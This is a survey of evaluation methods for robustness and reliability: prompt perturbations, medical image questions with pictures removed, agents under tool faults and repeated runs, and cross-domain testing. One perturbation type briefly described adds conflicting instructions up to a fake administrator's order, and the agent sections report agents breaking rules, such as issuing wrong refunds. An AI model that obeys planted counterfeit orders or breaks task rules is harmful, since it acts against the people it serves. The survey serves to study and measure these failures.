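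LAION-C will serve that purpose only for a limited time. The images and code are public, and *Back to Source* (2026) already uses the distortions to test methods that keep adjusting a model while it is in use. As copies spread across the web, later models may train on them. If they do, a rise in LAION-C scores will be as hard to interpret as a rise in ImageNet-C scores is now.

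## Stress-testing language models with altered prompts

Swapping two characters in a prompt, the text given to a language model, can turn 12 apples into 21, and deleting "not" can reverse a question's meaning. So before altering a prompt, a tester has to work out the right response to the new version.

| Alteration | Right response |
|---|---|
| Typos, paraphrase, reordered answer options | The same answer |
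| Correct option replaced by "None of these", or picture swapped for another | A different answer |
| Picture removed, or question built on an impossible premise | No answer, with the reason |

An invariance test changes a prompt in a way that should not change the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed such tests in 2020 as part of CheckList, a method for testing the behaviour of language software. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates for GSM-Symbolic, so that software could insert new numbers and calculate the answers. They also found that adding one clause that only looked relevant could cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

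A program that gives the same answer to everything passes every invariance test, so a tester also needs questions on which the answer should change. *LANTERN* (2026) describes one such test on small open models. Replacing the correct option with "None of these", which then becomes the right choice, caused the largest drops in accuracy in the study. Replacing a wrong option with the same words slightly raised accuracy for most models, so the phrase itself did not cause the drops.

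### Checking that the meaning survived

Typo tests on mathematics problems can easily mislead if the typos change numbers. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped neighbouring characters in a tenth of the words. Of the problems that four small open models had solved without typos, the models failed 77% when a swap fell in a number and 33% otherwise. Zhu and colleagues explain that a number usually appears only once, so a model can't recover it from the surrounding text. But a swap in a number can also create a different problem. If 12 becomes 21, a model that correctly solves the new problem is marked wrong. Those failures are weak evidence about robustness to typos, so testers should leave numbers unchanged.

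Paraphrasing can subtly change a question's meaning, so testers often ask a second language model whether the two versions mean the same thing. Tran (2026) adds two safeguards in *perturber*, which presents an IBM toolkit of 68 text alterations. The first is to measure edit distance, the number of character changes between the two texts, because a model judging only near-copies will approve them all. The second is to include a negative control, a set of alterations that do change the content, which the model should reject.

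Tran's judge, Llama 3.3-70B, accepted 15% of the negative controls and 67% of the alterations meant to preserve meaning. It accepted all the padding and formatting changes, but only 74% of the word-level ones. It also made at least one clear mistake, approving a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what models choose to protect first, used a stricter procedure. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two judges compared each rewrite with a list of details that had to survive. A rejection by either judge removed the item. The researchers then read 50 rewrites and found no change of meaning. They did not use the tested models' answers to decide which rewrites to keep; doing so would have biased the result. On the 262 prompts in the final comparison, four models showed no statistically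 reliable shift in their choices.

### Brittlebench

The broadest recent test of prompt sensitivity comes from a group mostly at Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 alterations to six sets of multiple-choice questions:

- Word changes: typos, dropped function words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt
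- Added context: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase
- Paraphrase: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o

They tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families. They also tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, a setting that makes the output nearly deterministic. They told these two to reply with only the letter of an option, and put no worked examples in the prompt. Some of the average accuracies, in per cent:

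| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 74.0 | 43.5 |
| Typos | 74.4 | 64.7 | 34.2 |
| Dropped function words | 74.1 | 65.6 | 37.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 72.2 | 69.5 | 34.1 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 76.8 | 73.2 | 21.9 |
| Spaces at both ends | 80.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Free rewording | 78.7 | 69.4 | 46.7 |

Llama 3.1-8B had the largest drop here, losing 21.6 points to quotation marks, which is where the paper's figure of about 21% comes from. GPT-5 lost the most to typos (9.3 points) and Claude to runs of spaces (6.5 points). To create the typos, the software gave every word a 50% chance of being altered and used the same probability for characters. Few people type that badly, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an ordinary user will see.

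Some of the loss may come from damaged questions. For the four riskiest word changes, three experts checked 35 questions from each set, and GPT-5 then judged 2,400 pairs. It found only five pairs (0.2%) in which the change had removed something the question needed, for example by splitting up "greater than". But GPT-5's judgments matched the experts' on only 94% of pairs. Since GPT-5 rejected almost none, the experts probably rejected the pairs on which they differed, and the real failure rate could be nearer 6%. Claude's average loss from word changes was 3.2 points, so damaged questions might explain a fair part of it.

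A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure excludes GPT-5 and Claude, and it includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new lists. Altering the spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, so it mostly reshuffled models with similar scores. Altering quotation marks gave 0.67 and altering line breaks gave 0.63, so the order changed much more.

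### Splitting the variance

A model's answers vary for two reasons: some questions are harder than others, and the same question can go right in one wording and wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with i for the question, j for the prompt version and n for the number of questions. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\left(\bar{Y}_i\right)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Var}_j\left(Y_{ij}\right)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

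where the bar marks a question's average over all prompt versions. Suppose a model answers four questions in four versions:

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

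The four averages (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0) have a variance of 0.125, which is the item-difficulty part. The mean of the last column is also 0.125, which is the prompt-sensitivity part. The total variance is 0.25, so prompt sensitivity accounts for half of it. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score.

Accuracy is 50% in every column because gains and losses cancel out, as they can on corrupted images. Tran reports a real case in which swapping easily confused words left each model's accuracy on a set of science questions almost unchanged, even though about fifty of each model's answers changed.

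A tester can't solve the problem by finding the best wording either. In the table, no version is better than another overall, and the best version of B is the worst version of C. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that this kind of mismatch accounts for 54% of the gap between a question's best and worst wording on average over four models, and more than 70% on two of the tasks.

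In Brittlebench, prompt sensitivity made up roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude. Those shares need some care:

- A question that a model always gets wrong, like D, adds nothing to prompt sensitivity, so failure looks like stability. Sadrieh therefore also reports the variance over only those questions that a model solves in at least one wording. In the table, that raises the prompt-sensitivity part from 0.125 to 0.167.
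- The score is a ratio, so it can be high when few answers change. A model that always gets 98 of 100 questions right, and gets the other two right half the time, also has a brittleness score of about 50%.
- Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so any random variation between runs counts as prompt sensitivity. Harsher alterations would also raise every model's score.

### Fragile models or rigid scoring

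*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) disputes that language models are as sensitive to wording as studies with altered prompts suggest. A scoring program that accepts only one exact answer format will mark a correct answer wrong if a new prompt leads the model to phrase it differently. With this rigid scoring, the rankings of open models under different prompts had an average correlation of 0.30 on a set of science questions. The average correlation rose to 0.92 when a language model judged the answers instead.

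Brittlebench shows signs of the same problem. When the prompt included worked examples, adding quotation marks cut Llama 3.1-8B's score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing among four options would get about 25%, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in many of the outputs. Romanou and colleagues describe scoring the open-weight models in two ways, by comparing the probabilities a model gives each option and by extracting a letter from a marked place in its written answer. They also report two sets of results. Without worked examples, padding lowered Llama 3.1-8B's score by an average of 2.4 points in one set and 9.5 in the other. The drop with quotation marks may therefore depend a good deal on the scoring. Counting unreadable answers separately would show whether it does.

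When a model is the judge, its verdicts can also depend on wording, because it reads a prompt too. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that testers have to measure this sensitivity. *MAWILE* (2026) does so for three judges, comparing how often verdicts flip after a harmless edit with how often they flip when the judge sees the same text again. On one dataset, Gemma 3 4B changed 0.3 to 0.4% of its verdicts on a repeat and 13.8 to 16.0% after an edit, so random variation explains very few of the flips after edits. On a set of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna flipped about 6% of its verdicts after harmless edits, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most accurate of the three judges, flipped about 12%.

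### Newer models and longer reasoning

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four sets, with neighbouring-key typos in a tenth of the words. Without reasoning, the model's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. The drop was larger at the high reasoning setting, from 90.5% to 75.8%, though samples this small leave a wide margin of error.

Step-by-step reasoning might help a model correct for typos in a prompt. Romanou and colleagues found a small benefit for Claude Opus 4.5, whose average drop in score shrank from 2.8 points to 2.4 with reasoning. Because reasoning can change the size of the drop, a tester should measure each reasoning setting separately. Clean accuracy, measured without alterations, doesn't reliably predict robustness, even for agents (models that act through tools). *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports that frontier models with identical clean scores can degrade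 very differently.

### Raising the severity in steps

Brittlebench's main results use one intensity for each alteration. Golsefid instead took the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based and altered them in seven ways, each at five levels of intensity. Six of the alterations should not change the answer: paraphrase, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable. A language model wrote 5,673 candidate versions, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks of their numbers and meaning.

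A model that receives a request for a level-3 paraphrase may write a level-2 one. Golsefid therefore labels most items by measured severity, using the share of the text that changed:

$$\text{magnitude} = 1 - \frac{2M}{T}$$

The magnitude of an alteration is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the original and altered texts. If two 100-character texts have 80 matching characters, the magnitude is 1 − 160/200 = 0.2. Each type of alteration has its own magnitude ranges for assigning levels. These levels reflect how much the text changed, but not how hard it became, since a heavy paraphrase can be easier to read than the original. For conflicting instructions, the level depends on how forceful the added text is, from "perhaps" up to a fake administrator's order.

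The collapse point is the first level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's own baseline:

$$\text{CP} = \min\{k : \text{acc}(L_k) < 0.80 \times \text{acc}(L_0)\}$$

L₀ is the unaltered test and Lₖ is level k. GPT-4o mini scored 89.3% on L₀, so it counts as collapsing at the first level where it scores below 71.4%.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
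| Baseline accuracy | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Collapse threshold | 78.4% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 57.8% |
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Typing noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Extra background | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |

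These are small or older models, but the table shows that GPT-4o mini has trouble with added text and Phi-4-mini with typing noise, which a single average would hide. The relative threshold can also make a weak model look better than it is. At 75% accuracy, o4-mini would count as collapsed, while Phi-4-mini at 60% would not, even though o4-mini would still give more correct answers.

For unanswerable questions, the five levels are different types of problem, not degrees of severity. The models flagged 92 to 95% of questions with missing information. On questions with impossible premises, three of them flagged only 7 to 8% and Phi-4-mini flagged 47%. When they didn't flag the problem, they did the arithmetic and returned a number. Golsefid's overall curve falls steeply at level 5, with o4-mini dropping to 65%, largely because the impossible premises are all at that level. It would therefore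 be misleading to read the curve as a response to rising severity.

### Medical questions with missing pictures

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran six stress tests at Microsoft on questions that pair a short case description with a medical image. Most of the questions came from two journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). The first five tests gave these accuracies, in per cent:

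| Test | Items | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Image removed, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| 1. Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.9 | 37.3 |
| 2. Image removed, items that need it | 175 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 46.3 | 3.4 |
| 3. Options reordered, no image | 175 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 3. Options reordered, with image | 175 | 66.3 | 70.9 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
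| 4. All wrong options replaced, no image | 175 | 37.7 | 20.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 4. All wrong options replaced, with image | 175 | 66.3 | 90.9 | 46.3 | 84.0 |
| 5. Image swapped to fit a wrong option | 40 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 36.7 | 41.7 |

In the sixth test, on about 100 questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. Reviewers also found that some correct answers included invented descriptions of the image.

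Test 2 has 175 questions that clinicians judged unanswerable without the image, often just "What is the diagnosis?" With five options, guessing would get 20% right, or 35 questions. GPT-5 got 66 right without the images, far too many for luck, so something in the text was helping. The model might have favored common diagnoses, used a pattern in how the question writers chose wrong options, or remembered the published quiz. Gu and colleagues call these shortcuts because they raise the score without any reading of the image.

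In Test 4, the researchers replaced the wrong options with ones from other questions, and GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to exactly 20%. The original set of options must therefore have carried the information GPT-5 used. It may have relied on a pattern in the wrong options, or it may have remembered the questions, since a list of five diagnoses identifies a quiz question much better than "What is the diagnosis?" does.

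The reordering test is harder to interpret. After reordering, GPT-5 answered ten fewer items correctly without the image and eight more with it. Gu and colleagues treat the loss as a sign of shortcuts and suggest that the gain may be chance, but the two changes are nearly the same size, so the loss may be chance too.

In test 5, the right answer changes with the image. Gu and colleagues take GPT-5's 32-point fall in accuracy as evidence that it relies on memorised links between images and answers, though the new images may also be harder. But a model that ignored the image would give the same answer both times, so its two accuracies could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it switched correctly from the old answer to the new one on at least 35% of the items. GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly, but its two accuracies add up to only 78%, so the small change doesn't prove that it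 used the images.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% in test 2, far below chance, because it often declined to answer. The prompt asked for only an option, so the scoring counted declining as an error, although in a clinic it would usually be the right thing to do. Suppose one model answers all of 100 such questions and gets 38 right, while another declines 90 and gets three of the other ten right. The first has 38% accuracy and the second 3%, but the first gives 62 wrong diagnoses and the second seven. Reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately shows this difference. Golsefid's scoring of unanswerable questions goes further by giving full marks for saying what is wrong with the question and none for a confident answer.

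Gu and colleagues also combine the five tests into one robustness score, which mixes incompatible aims. A model loses marks in the part based on test 1 if its accuracy falls when the image is removed, and in the part based on test 2 if its accuracy without the image stays above chance. The 175 items come from the same NEJM set, so a model can lose marks on those questions for either behaviour.

In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) altered the patient's story. In one test of 40 cases, the patient contradicts the clinical evidence, for example by denying alcohol use despite laboratory results that point to it. This contradiction should not change the diagnosis. The flip rate, the share of initially correct judgements that a model reverses, was 27% for GPT-5 and 6% for DeepSeek.

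A compressed version of a Qwen model had an even lower flip rate, 5%. But when Shen, Wu and Yu added irrelevant detail to the cases, it scored only 1.06 for extracting the medically important facts, compared with 4.98 for GPT-5. They conclude that the compressed model's answers rarely changed because it picked up so little of the patient's story, including the part meant to mislead it.

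## Testing agents under faults and repeated runs

An AI agent that handles an airline's customer service might look up a booking, check the fare rules, ask the customer a question and issue a refund. Calling tools, changing records and adapting to intermediate results make such an agent useful but also harder to evaluate, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A tester can alter the agent's tools and data as well as its prompt. The agent can also succeed on one run and fail on the next even if the tester changes nothing.

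*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web software, compared two sets of first attempts at 980 tasks by the same model, under the same conditions and at temperature zero. On 113 tasks (11.5%), one attempt passed and the other failed. If someone had reworded the prompts between the two sets, they could easily have blamed the rewording for these differences.

As with altered prompts, the overall score can stay steady while results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 scenarios, and its quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Yet the agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and got mixed results on the other 16.

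The computing resources available during a test also affect an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on one coding benchmark between the set-ups with the most and the least resources. A fair comparison therefore needs the same resources in both conditions and several baseline runs.

### The protocol

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code. The second is a set of airline tasks from *τ-bench* (2024), in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and passes if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used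 the remaining 26.

| Condition | What changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the model allows it |
| Tool faults | Replies from tools | Software selects 20% of calls for a timeout, server error, rate limit or similar fault |
| Changed interfaces | Names and formats | "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM |
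| Paraphrased instructions | The wording of the task | GPT-4o writes five versions with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments |

Each of the three altered conditions gets a robustness score, which is the share of accuracy retained, capped at 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{Acc}_{0}},\ 1\right)$$

Acc₀ is baseline accuracy. The average of the three scores is the agent's overall robustness.

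### Eight successes in ten runs

Consistency is a separate property from robustness, because it concerns repeated runs under the same conditions. One measure of it, pass^k, comes from *τ-bench* and is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k runs. The older measure pass@k is the chance that it succeeds on at least one. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs of a task, the estimates are

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

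and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. For a task that succeeds on 8 runs of 10:

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 98% | 62% |
| 3 | 100% | 47% |
| 5 | 100% | 22% |

For k = 5, there are 56 ways to pick five of the eight successes and 252 ways to pick any five of the ten runs, so the estimated chance that all five runs succeed is 56/252, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but that shortcut is too high on average because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

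Pass^k can differ between agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always passes 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20 has a pass^5 of 80%. If it instead had an 80% chance of passing each task on each run, its pass^5 would be 33%. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first agent because its owner can learn which tasks to give to a person.

Recent models still show a wide gap between pass@3 and pass^3. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that make changes in software products, GPT-5.5 scored 83.0% on pass@3 and 57.6% on pass^3, while Kimi-K3 scored 87.6% and 58.8%.

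An agent that fails every run is perfectly consistent, but its pass^k is zero, so pass^k mixes consistency with ability. Outcome consistency is meant to keep them apart. The February 2026 preprint by Rabanser and colleagues defines it as

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{s_t^2}{p_t(1-p_t)+\epsilon}\right)$$

where T is the number of tasks, p_t is the share of runs that succeed on task t, s_t² is the sample variance of those results, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With 8 successes in 10 runs, p(1 − p) is 0.16 and the sample variance is 1.6/9, or 0.178. The task scores 1 − 0.178/0.16 = −0.11.

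A task with 5 successes in 10 also scores −0.11, as does every other task with mixed results, because p(1 − p) cancels out. Tasks that always pass or always fail score 1, so the formula only counts how many tasks had the same result on every run. A more informative score would be one minus the ratio of p(1 − p) to 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail result can have. That score is 0.36 for 8 successes in 10 and 0 for 5 in 10. *New Paper*, a blog post about the study by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, but that range predates a correction to the metric.

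Some papers use "robustness" to mean consistency. *SEATauBench* (2026), for example, divides pass^3 by average accuracy and calls the result a robustness measure, although nothing changes between the three runs. The 8-in-10 task would score 0.58 on this measure.

### Results for the 15 models

The models date from March 2024 to May 2026. Over that period, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while the combined reliability score rose slowly. This score is an average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates.

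Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to tool faults and changed interfaces on the airline tasks, and also did well on GAIA. They were less robust to paraphrased instructions. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline system allows few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on the open web a misreading can lead an agent to start the wrong search.

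Across repeated runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Whether they succeeded was the least stable part of their behaviour.

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate. It improved in newer models, especially Claude models, although every agent was overconfident on the airline tasks. Most models' confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing their successes from their failures on the airline tasks, and on GAIA this ability stagnated or got worse.

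The paraphrasing result calls for some caution because the group describes filtering out very short paraphrases, but not checking that the rest kept the meaning. One of its examples makes the question easier. The original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase says the tower is in France and asks about Paris, which gives away the first two steps.

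### Faults that reach the agent

The design of the test may explain much of the high scores under tool faults. When the software selects a call for a fault, it first makes up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Rabanser and colleagues describe these as retries by the agent, but in their pseudocode the attempts happen before the agent receives a reply. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a fault reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls. In a task with ten calls, the agent has about a 19% chance of encountering at least one fault.

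Longer-lasting faults do much more damage. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and software. They took their mix of faults from problem reports in 1,774 public code repositories. Of these faults, 91% are permanent (they recur on every call until someone fixes them), 8% are intermittent and under 1% are transient.

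The experiment covered 25 tasks with two open-weight models, three agent frameworks and three random seeds, and paired each of the 450 faulted runs with a fault-free run of the same task. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its score than the 20-billion-parameter model. Agents still finished 88 to 97% of runs, so a test that counted only crashes would have missed most of the drop in scores.

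Iannillo and colleagues call this mix a stress profile, because people are more likely to report faults that persist. A permanently broken tool can also make a task impossible. The best an agent can then do is say so, so a low completion score doesn't show that it handled the fault badly. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs, and excluding those runs increases the drop from 60% to 67%.

The two studies are compatible because one tests mostly temporary faults and the other mostly permanent ones. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that any reliability claim needs stated operating conditions. For a fault test, these include how often a fault reaches the agent, how long it lasts and whether the task can still be done.

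It also matters whether the agent can see the fault. A timeout is obvious, but a week-old price looks like any other price. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded tool replies and replayed them with one of 12 types of fault, so they could test a fix against the identical fault. For the weakest of their five agents, automatic retries raised success after timeouts to 100%, from as low as 30%. With stale data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever fix they tried.

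Silent faults make it harder to say what the agent did wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults such as a booking system that replies "success" without changing the reservation, which an agent can discover by reading the reservation again. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it, but in 27 of those it saw the evidence only after it had first used the information. Only the other 17 runs could show an agent disregarding evidence it already had. Never checking is a different weakness and would need a different fix.

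### What the capped ratio hides

Because the robustness score can't exceed 1, an agent that improves from 50% to 60% gets the same score as one that stays at 50%. The cap therefore hides improvements, which may mean that the altered tasks are easier, as in the Eiffel Tower example. It also turns random variation into an apparent loss. If an alteration has no effect and two measurements give ratios of 0.95 and 1.05, their average is 1, but capping them lowers the average to 0.975. Publishing the uncapped ratio avoids both problems.

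As with corrupted images, a ratio can favour a weak system. With agents, another reason is that weak ones mostly solve short tasks, which involve fewer tool calls and so fewer chances for a fault. The table compares two invented agents on 100 tasks, where each call has a 5% chance of a fault that ruins the task.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two-call tasks solved without faults | 20 | 20 |
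| Ten-call tasks solved without faults | 0 | 60 |
| Tasks solved with faults | 18 | 54 |
| Robustness score | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The strong agent handles faults exactly as well as the weak one on the tasks they share, and it solves three times as many tasks under faults. It gets the lower score because it can also do long tasks. Comparing the agents only on tasks that both usually solve would remove this effect. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found no clear link between task difficulty and robustness to faults, but so few faults reached the agents that a link would have been hard to see.

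### Why safety stays out of the average

Agents can do harm while completing a task, for example by refunding too much money. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o check each run for broken rules and rate how serious they were. Their safety score is

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

with severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They leave this score out of the combined reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks, and none otherwise, has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were all 0.80, a four-part average would be 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an agent that never does harm.

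Keeping the safety score separate solves only part of the problem, because that score is an average in which severe violations in 1% of tasks count the same as minor ones in 4%. The group's counts by severity are more useful. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke the fewest rules, severe violations were rare, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind.

### Changes before a run and during it

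The interface changes in this protocol are in place before the agent takes its first step. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robot arms, tests whether timing matters. It has 22 static shifts, which someone sets before the run, and 20 runtime interventions, which occur once the robot is already moving. Several come in matched pairs. These are the average success rates for a model called LingBot-VA, which succeeds 98.5% of the time under normal conditions:

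| Change | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| The place where the robot must put the object moves | 56.7% | 29.2% |
| The camera changes | 6.3% | 60.8% |

Moving the target did more harm during the run than before it, probably because the robot had already started towards the old position. The camera change did far more harm from the start than midway. One likely reason is that a robot whose camera changes midway has already done part of the job with a normal view. So a tester can't infer the effect of a change midway from its effect at the start, or the reverse. For example, an agent that copes with a new date format at the start of a booking may still fail if the format changes halfway through.

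Separate tests also don't show what happens when changes coincide. In one *LIBERO-Pro2.0* experiment, five models each succeeded about 70% of the time or more under either of two static shifts alone, but only 9 to 13% of the time under both. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests software agents under combined changes, pairing each of two fault rates with each of three levels of altered instructions. It runs each combination only twice, too few times to distinguish a combined effect on a single task from an agent's ordinary inconsistency.

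## Testing in a domain the model was not trained on

To find out how a model copes with a new domain, such as another hospital, camera or country, a tester follows four steps:

1. Define the domains, for example by the hospital that took each image.
2. Set aside every item from one or more domains.
3. Train the model and choose its settings using only the remaining domains.
4. Report accuracy separately on new items from the training domains and on the held-out domains.

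A common mistake is to pool the data from all the hospitals and split it at random. The training and test sets then both contain images from every hospital, so the test measures only in-distribution accuracy, no matter how many hospitals contributed.

The cross-domain gap is a model's accuracy in its training domain minus its accuracy in a domain absent from its training. If A(S→T) is the accuracy on domain T of a model trained on domain S, then

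$$\text{gap} = A(S \to S) - A(S \to T)$$

### A car classifier on six datasets

In 2011, Torralba and Efros pointed out in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that almost nobody had tested vision systems on datasets they weren't trained on. They trained the same kind of car classifier on each of six photograph collections and tested every classifier on all six. Each test used 50 pictures with a car and 1,000 without, so cars were equally common in every test. The score is average precision, which rises towards 100 as a classifier gets better at ranking pictures with a car above the rest.

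| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech101 | MSRC | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **28.2** | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | **34.0** | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
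| Caltech101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | **68.4** | 26.8 |

The average score for recognising cars was 53.4 on the collection used for training and 27.5 on the others, even though most of the collections came from the internet and had much the same purpose. The cars differed between collections. Caltech101 tended to show them from the side, for instance, and ImageNet had many racing cars. When Torralba and Efros gave another classifier only cropped cars from five collections, it identified the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% by chance.

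They also reported each classifier's percentage drop, which was 7% for PASCAL and 73% for Caltech101, and concluded that Caltech101 had "virtually no observed generalization". These drops are misleading for this task, because the two classifiers did about equally well on the four datasets that were new to both. The PASCAL classifier averaged 29.7 and the Caltech101 classifier 28.5. The drops differ so much because Caltech101's own test is very easy. Its classifier scored 96.9 there, while PASCAL's scored 35.2 on its own test. The conclusion about Caltech101 is better supported for the harder task of locating the car in the picture, where PASCAL averaged 60.7 and Caltech101 24.9 on the same four datasets.

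### Separating difficulty from failure to transfer

A reference model, trained in the target domain, shows how hard the target domain is. It splits the gap into two parts:

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{A(S \to S) - A(T \to T)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{A(T \to T) - A(S \to T)}_{\text{failure to transfer}}$$

On the five other datasets, the PASCAL classifier averaged 32.6, while classifiers trained on those datasets averaged 57.0 (their scores are in bold in the table). The PASCAL classifier therefore transferred badly, losing 24.4 points, but the other datasets were easier by 21.8 points, so the measured gap was only 2.6 points.

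In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) recommend comparing a model's accuracy in a new domain with that of a reference model trained on data from that domain. In one task, a model finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, making the heads harder to pick out, so a model could do worse in a new region even if what it learned transfers fully. Few regions have enough labelled photographs to train a full reference model, so Koh and colleagues replaced part of the original training set with photographs from the target regions. This mixed model had an accuracy of 63.3% on the target regions, compared with 49.6% for the model trained without target data. Both models were tested on the same regions, so difficulty can't explain the 13.7-point difference. The true drop in accuracy from the shift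 may be slightly larger, because the mixed model has to fit both sets of regions at once.

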